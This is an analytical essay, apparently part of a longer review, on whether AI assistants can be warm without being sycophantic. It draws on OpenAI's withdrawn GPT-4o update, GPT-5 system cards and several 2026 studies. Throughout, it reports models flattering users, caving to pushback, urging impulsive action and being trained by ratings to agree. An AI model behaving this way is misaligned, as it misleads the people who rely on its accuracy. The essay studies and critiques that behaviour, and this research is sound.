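Even a friendly comparison group could mislead. Tracey's *An Examination of the Complementarity of Interpersonal Behavior* took account of base rates, meaning how common each response is whatever came before it. Studies of assistants must do the same, because an assistant that is warm in 95 per cent of its replies to everybody will answer 95 per cent of friendly messages warmly without adjusting its warmth to the user's.

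### A patient programmed to be complementary

Pielage and colleagues report complementarity between people and a language model, but they built it into the system. In their study, 40 participants talked to a virtual patient who wanted an appointment and was dominant and uncooperative at the start. The patient had five states on each axis, from very low to very high, each with written instructions. For example, a moderately submissive patient was instructed to leave decisions to the other person and use phrases like "I'm not sure, but...".

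After each message, the system estimated the user's warmth and dominance and drew a new state for the patient on each axis. With the weights that the researchers found to work well, the probabilities for the next state were:

Next state = 0.5 × current state + 0.1 × default state + 0.3 × previous probabilities + 0.1 × user's state

The first two terms also give some weight to neighbouring states. To produce a negative correlation for dominance, the system reverses the order of the user's states before adding them. If the states run from 0 to 4 and the user is firmly at 4, the last term adds a probability of 0.1 to state 0, the most submissive. For warmth, the system keeps the original order.

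As expected, the patient became friendlier when users treated it kindly. Its dominance also fell, although most users stayed moderate and became only slightly more submissive. In some conversations of more than 15 turns, users grew frustrated and more dominant, but the patient occasionally became dominant again instead of yielding. Pielage and colleagues attribute this to randomness in the choice of states. In one 50-turn conversation, the user and the patient took turns leading, and their warmth rose and fell together.

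The study shows that a language model can play a complementary character when software gives it instructions at each turn, but not that a model complements its users unprompted. GPT-4.1 wrote the patient's replies by following instructions that the formula chose. If the researchers had left out the reversal, it would have received instructions to answer dominance with dominance.

The users had no such instructions, so their side of the conversation is more informative. They were somewhat submissive at first, as complementarity predicts for people facing a dominant patient. But the study had no group with a milder patient, and its text analyser was poor at scoring dominance. To test the model itself, researchers could remove the formula, keep only the patient's name and background, and vary how forcefully the user speaks.

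### Insistence as evidence

A model might give way to an insistent user without responding to dominance at all. Suppose it gives its own answer a 70 per cent chance of being right and the user's answer 30 per cent. Suppose also that people are three times as likely to insist when they are right as when they are wrong. The odds in favour of the user's answer become:

(0.30 ÷ 0.70) × 3 = 1.29

This is a probability of 56 per cent, so the model should change its answer. If a tentative objection were only 1.5 times as likely from someone who was right, the probability would be 39 per cent and the model should keep its answer. The model would yield to the confident user and resist the tentative one, as complementarity predicts, but only because it had weighed the evidence sensibly.

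A model could also have learned that agreement gets good ratings. In Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, 1,000 people discussed a controversial topic with GPT-5, which was told to argue for or against it. Participants found the model more trustworthy, competent, warm and persuasive when it shared their opinion. An insistent user makes their opinion clear, so training on such ratings would reward agreement with that user, whatever their manner.

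Training on ratings might even teach a model to complement its user, if people like partners who complement them. The evidence conflicts. In *Spontaneous interpersonal complementarity in the lab*, people who tended to complement their partner more were liked more by that partner. But Eder and colleagues cite an experiment by Ruijten in which dominant people preferred a dominant restaurant-ranking system and submissive people preferred a submissive one.

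Neither alternative easily explains Parikh's results. "I've settled on Luna" and "Luna is the better choice, right?" both reveal what the user prefers, yet many models agreed more with one than the other. In factual disputes, researchers could distinguish between the explanations by varying the user's manner and knowledge separately.

| Situation | Complementarity | Insistence as evidence | Agreement for ratings |
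|---|---|---|---|
| A timid user gives good reasons for a different answer | keeps its answer | gives way | gives way |
| A bossy user admits to guessing | gives way | keeps its answer | gives way |
| The same bossy user, but the model knows that only accuracy earns a good rating | gives way | keeps its answer | keeps its answer |

A bossy request that expresses no opinion would make a particularly clean test. "Tell me the capital of Australia, and be quick about it" gives the model no evidence for any answer and no view to agree with. If the model still sounded more submissive than after a polite version of the question, complementarity would be the better explanation.

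## Can a model be trained to be warm and still stand its ground?

OpenAI says it has made ChatGPT friendlier without making it more sycophantic, but it gave no figures in the announcement. Researchers outside the company have only partly separated warmth from sycophancy. They have also found that training a model to stand its ground can make it ignore users who are right.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

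In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, to make its default personality feel more intuitive, but withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes the new replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous". A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Urging someone to act on impulse is hardly submissive, and is closer to the effusive praise for the scissors shop, at 45 degrees, than to the apologetic surrender at 315.

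OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which score replies for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a kind correction 0.8 and an agreeable error 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings make up a share *w* of the total reward, the two replies score:

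Kind correction = 0.8 × (1 − *w*) + 0.5 × *w* = 0.8 − 0.3*w*

Agreeable error = 0.5 × (1 − *w*) + 0.9 × *w* = 0.5 + 0.4*w*

The correction scores higher as long as *w* is below 0.43. If *w* starts at 0.2, the correction still scores higher after a change that adds 0.15, but a second such change raises *w* to 0.5, and the model learns to agree.

OpenAI's usual tests showed good results before the release, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but the release process included no test for sycophancy, and OpenAI went by the users' reactions. The company later called this the wrong decision. User approval is poor evidence here because it doesn't show whether people like a model for being warmer or for agreeing with them more.

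### GPT-5 and the complaints about coldness

In training GPT-5, OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report OpenAI issued with the model, gives the results. On a fixed set of messages, GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040, with lower scores being better. In early trials with real users, the fast model gave sycophantic replies 69 per cent less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75 per cent less often to paying users. OpenAI made these measurements itself and called the trial results preliminary.

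Users soon complained that the new model felt too cold, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*. Many also found its answers shorter and less engaging, as TechCentral.ie reported in *OpenAI tweaks GPT-5 to make it ‘warmer and less annoying’* (2025). So sycophancy fell and the model seemed to lose warmth at the same time, as one would expect if the two are linked. But GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many ways, and short answers can feel cold whether or not they agree with the user.

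OpenAI responded in August by subtly changing GPT-5's tone. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* quotes the announcement, which promised small touches such as "Good question" and "Great start", "not flattery". OpenAI also claimed that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy compared with the previous personality. Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* objects that OpenAI didn't explain how praising what users write differs from sycophancy.

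The objection is fair if the model says "Good question" to everyone, because not every question deserves the praise. Still, OpenAI could be right that the change didn't make the model agree with more false claims. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that models represent praise and agreement along largely separate directions, so a slight increase in one need not increase the other.

A small rise in sycophancy is also hard to detect. If the share of sycophantic replies rose from 5 per cent to 6 per cent after the change, a test would need about 8,000 replies from each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. A finding of "no rise" is therefore hard to interpret without the number of replies and the margin of error.

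### Later updates and system cards

OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model again on 3 October 2025, after working with more than 170 mental health experts. It wanted the model to recognise distress, respond with care and guide people towards help from others. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares this version with the one from 15 August on two new tests, each with a maximum score of 1. The score for handling emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT, rose from 0.507 to 0.976. The score for handling signs of delusion, psychosis or mania rose from 0.273 to 0.926. OpenAI chose test cases that its models had handled badly.

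The addendum has no warmth score, so the October version could have lost warmth as it improved. If it was as warm as the August version, it is a good example of a model that became firmer without becoming colder. The addendum also gives no score for GPT-5 before the August change to a friendlier tone, so it doesn't show whether that change had made emotional reliance worse.

In November, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant, which it described as more conversational than its earlier chat model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that GPT-5.1 Instant scored slightly lower on the emotional reliance test than the October version, but higher than the August one. Early measurements with real users also suggested a decline for this model, though with low statistical confidence. The addendum contains no sycophancy score.

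An OpenAI spokesperson said in Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) that warmth and sycophancy "come from different behaviors in the model" and that OpenAI can train and test them independently. On this account, ChatGPT can become friendlier without becoming more agreeable or less accurate. The title of a LessWrong post, *GPT-5.1 Follows Custom Instructions and Glazes*, contradicts this ("glazing" is slang for lavish praise), but it is one commentator's judgement.

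The spokesperson's conclusion doesn't follow from having two separate tests. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng and colleagues scored validation and indirectness separately, but training Llama-8B to validate less also halved its excess indirectness. To support the claim, OpenAI would have to publish warmth and sycophancy scores for the same model before and after a change of tone.

Anthropic also tests its Claude models for sycophancy, and its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 includes this in a broad alignment assessment. *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026), a press report, describes the results for a later model. Anthropic used Petri 2.0, an auditing tool that scores bad behaviour from 1 to 10 by frequency and severity. Opus 4.7 scored about the same as earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and better than Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20. However, Anthropic's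 expert testers found it prone to "sycophantic agreement under pushback". A model can therefore score well overall and still tend to give in when users object.

### Personalisation and the model's role

Assistants increasingly adapt to what they know about a user, such as their personality, preferences and earlier conversations. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) tested how this affects nine leading models on five datasets of advice, moral judgements and debates. Personalisation generally increased "affective alignment", which includes emotional validation, hedging and deference. Its effect on whether models adopted users' beliefs depended on the model's role. Personalised models challenged users' assumptions more when they acted as advisers, but as social peers they abandoned their positions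 significantly more often when users challenged them.

Further tests indicated that longer prompts and demographic information alone did not cause these effects.

The study doesn't isolate warmth, because affective alignment mixes validation with deference. The advisers' replies may have become both warmer and more tentative while disagreeing more, like a doctor who says "I'm sorry, this must be frustrating, but I wonder whether the tablets are really the problem". Such a model would sound submissive while holding its position. Even so, the same kind of personalisation had opposite effects in the two roles, which is evidence against a fixed link between an emotionally attentive manner and giving way. People expect an adviser to know better than they do, and perhaps models have learned this expectation.

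### Comfort without help

A warm assistant can also fail without agreeing to anything false. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026) describes a user who has just lost their job, has two months of savings and asks what to do first. One reply tells the user to take time to process the news and reach out to friends. A better one acknowledges the fear, then tells the user to file for unemployment benefits today, work out their monthly spending and check their health insurance.

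Ariel and Laban call the first kind of failure goal displacement, and identify it with a deletion test. Raters mentally remove every sentence that only offers support, then judge whether the rest is still a complete answer. Ariel and Laban scored 4,134 replies from 18 models to the benchmark's 230 invented scenarios, without knowing which model had written each reply. Independent raters scored a sample of 191 replies, and their scores agreed closely with Ariel and Laban's (.82).

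In 130 scenarios, a hard fact made the obvious answer wrong. Depending on the model, 0 to 37.7 per cent of replies failed the test. Across 15 models, the failure rate correlated at −.71 with users' ratings in Chatbot Arena. Models with higher ratings therefore tended to give more substantive replies, so people don't always prefer comforting replies to helpful ones.

Training can make a large difference. Ariel and Laban tested OLMo-2 at successive stages of its training. Half of the 130 scenarios combined a hard fact with emotional distress, so the ideal reply had to be both kind and practical. The model failed in 52.3 per cent of these scenarios after fine-tuning on example replies, but in only 13.8 per cent after direct preference optimisation. However, a curt reply full of good advice also passes the deletion test, so the model could have improved partly by becoming less warm.

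Another 35 scenarios tested for the opposite failure, in which a distressed user wanted only emotional support but the model offered solutions the user hadn't asked for. The worst model did this 41.9 per cent of the time, and the rate was substantial even in some models that almost never failed to give practical help.

Ariel and Laban also showed that practical help is different from candour. In one condition of a smaller experiment, 35.0 per cent of replies were sycophantic but only 7.5 per cent displaced the user's goal. For example, a model can praise a bad business plan and still give complete instructions for carrying it out.

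### Steering warmth and sycophancy together

A more direct way to test whether warmth and sycophancy are independent is to push a model towards warmth and away from sycophancy at the same time. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* on Llama 2 7B Chat, a small, old model. The model chose between two answers, and the table shows how often it favoured the sycophantic or the warm one.

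| Steering | Sycophantic | Warm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| Towards warmth | 84.5% | 66.0% |
| Away from sycophancy | 46.0% | 26.5% |
| Both, by ordinary addition | 51.5% | 30.0% |
| Both, with the new method | 51.5% | 43.0% |

Steering the model only away from sycophancy reduced its warmth by more than half. Adding the warmth direction in the ordinary way restored very little of that loss, while the new method restored almost half. With the new method, the model still favoured the sycophantic answer about half the time. In the second row, warmth rose without an increase in sycophancy, but this is weak evidence that the two are independent, because sycophancy was already high and the gain in warmth was small.

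The new method describes an activation by its coordinates along the warmth and sycophancy directions, and sets both to chosen values instead of adding a fixed amount. The warmth value comes from the average warm example, and the sycophancy value from the average non-sycophantic one.

The eight invented replies used earlier to explain activation directions show why this may work only partly. Most of the warm replies in that example were also deferential, which gave a warmth direction of (4, 2) and a deference direction of (2, 4). The average warm reply is (4, 3), or ⅚ of the warmth direction plus ⅓ of the deference direction. The average firm reply is (1, 0), or ⅓ of warmth minus ⅙ of deference. Taking the warmth coordinate from the former and the deference coordinate from the latter gives:

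⅚ × (4, 2) − ⅙ × (2, 4) = (3, 1)

A fully warm and firm reply would be at (4, 0), so this one is a quarter less warm and keeps a quarter of the deference. With two replies of each type instead, the same method gives (4, 0).

Ogasawara and colleagues seem to have had a similar imbalance in their real data. When they plotted their training examples by warmth and sycophancy, almost none were warm without being sycophantic. They suspect that some examples meant to show only one trait showed both. The lost warmth may therefore reflect a shortage of warm disagreement in the data more than a limit of the model.

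### When the user is right

Suppose an assistant tells the owner of the scissors shop that about one person in ten is left-handed, and the owner insists that it's half. The assistant should keep its answer. But if it later calculates a year's rent at £1,200 a month as £12,400, and the owner objects that it should be £14,400, the assistant should change its answer.

A fair test needs both situations. The table shows how often three invented assistants change their answers in 100 disputes of each kind.

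| Assistant | User is wrong | User is right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 80 | 85 | 5 |
| Stubborn | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| Discerning | 10 | 85 | 75 |

The stubborn assistant is no better than the compliant one at telling good objections from bad ones, but it would look as good as the discerning one if every user in the test were wrong.

Training against sycophancy can produce this kind of stubbornness. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested four small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on four sets of questions. When a model had answered correctly, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked "Are you sure?" When it had answered incorrectly, it received a reference note with supporting evidence. Before any intervention, the models gave up 17 to 74 per cent of their correct answers under pressure and corrected 54 to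 64 per cent of their wrong ones when given the evidence. When the user presented the same note as a personal opinion, the models corrected fewer, 40 to 56 per cent.

Ma and colleagues then used direct preference optimisation to train the models to resist pressure, accept evidence, or do both. The table shows the effects on Llama-3.1-8B in percentage points. Less giving way and more corrections are improvements.

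| Questions | Resist pressure only: giving way | Resist pressure only: corrections | Both aims: giving way | Both aims: corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | −26.6 | +0.1 | −20.8 | +11.9 |
| PopQA (obscure facts) | −41.9 | +9.6 | −46.9 | +13.5 |
| EX-FEVER (fact checking) | −32.9 | −53.7 | −26.4 | +0.9 |
| AQuA (mathematics) | −25.9 | −18.3 | +11.1 | +7.3 |

On the fact-checking questions, training the model only to resist pressure made it much less responsive to evidence. Training it for both aims almost completely avoided this, but made it give in to pressure more often in mathematics. Among the other models, training for both aims did not improve both behaviours together on two of the four question sets for Llama-3.2, one for Gemma and three for Qwen. Qwen had resisted pressure well from the start, and training it to resist more made it give in more often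 on all four sets.

The difficulty may lie partly in how the models work. Ma and colleagues found that many of the same components contribute to giving way and to accepting evidence, and that the directions for the two partly align. Making the directions perpendicular before steering helped modestly, and only in some models.

In this test, the models received evidence only when they were wrong, so a model that believed every reference note, true or false, would score perfectly. A more complete test would include users who are right but give no reasons and users who support a false claim with a convincing note. It would also measure the warmth of the replies separately, since a model can accept a correction coldly ("Fine, £14,400") or reject one kindly. This study didn't measure warmth.

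### A habit or a real conflict?

Warmth and sycophancy may be linked only by habit. The best argument for this is that people soften criticism when they want to be kind, so training data contains little warm disagreement. People can be both warm and assertive, so there is no obvious reason a model couldn't learn the combination from enough examples. The improvement in OLMo-2 suggests that ordinary preference training can already bring kind replies closer to useful ones.

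Such examples would need to be warm in every case but agree only when the user is right. Correct answers in a friendly tone may not be enough, since Shi and colleagues' models became less honest under pressure even after training on warm replies to test-like questions. A useful experiment would be to train one copy of a model on 2,000 warm replies, half to users who are right and half to users who are wrong, with a kind correction for each mistake. A second copy would be trained on replies to the same users, equally warm but without the corrections. If only the second copy accepted more false beliefs afterwards, the cause would be the missing corrections rather than the warm tone.

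The argument that warmth and firmness conflict starts with what users want. Someone who has spent five years on a novel and asks whether it's ready for publishers hopes to hear yes. If the answer is no, even the kindest reply will disappoint them, and an assistant that says yes will probably get a better rating. The rejection letters arrive months later, too late to affect that rating. OpenAI blamed the sycophancy of its GPT-4o update partly on too much attention to short-term feedback. Such feedback will keep favouring the pleasant answer, however many kind corrections the training data contains.

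This argument is strong, but it concerns how users feel, while the warmth axis describes how the model behaves. An observer could rate the honest reply as very warm even though it upset the novelist. On this view, developers can make an assistant both warm and candid if they accept that users will sometimes like it less.

Comforting a user without agreeing with them is harder when they are grieving. A user whose father has died might write, "At least he had the best doctors in the country". If that isn't true, correcting it would be accurate, but most people would find it cold. Saying nothing about the doctors isn't sycophantic if the user isn't asking for a judgement and no decision depends on it. The conflict between comfort and accuracy becomes serious when the same user asks whether to recommend the hospital to a friend.

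Experienced counsellors could help establish how often warmth and candour conflict. They would write two replies to each of a hundred mistaken users, one with a correction and one without, making both as warm as they can. Other people would then rate the warmth of each reply. If the replies with corrections scored just as high, a model would not have to choose between warmth and candour in those cases. If they scored lower despite the counsellors' skill, better training data alone would not remove the difference.
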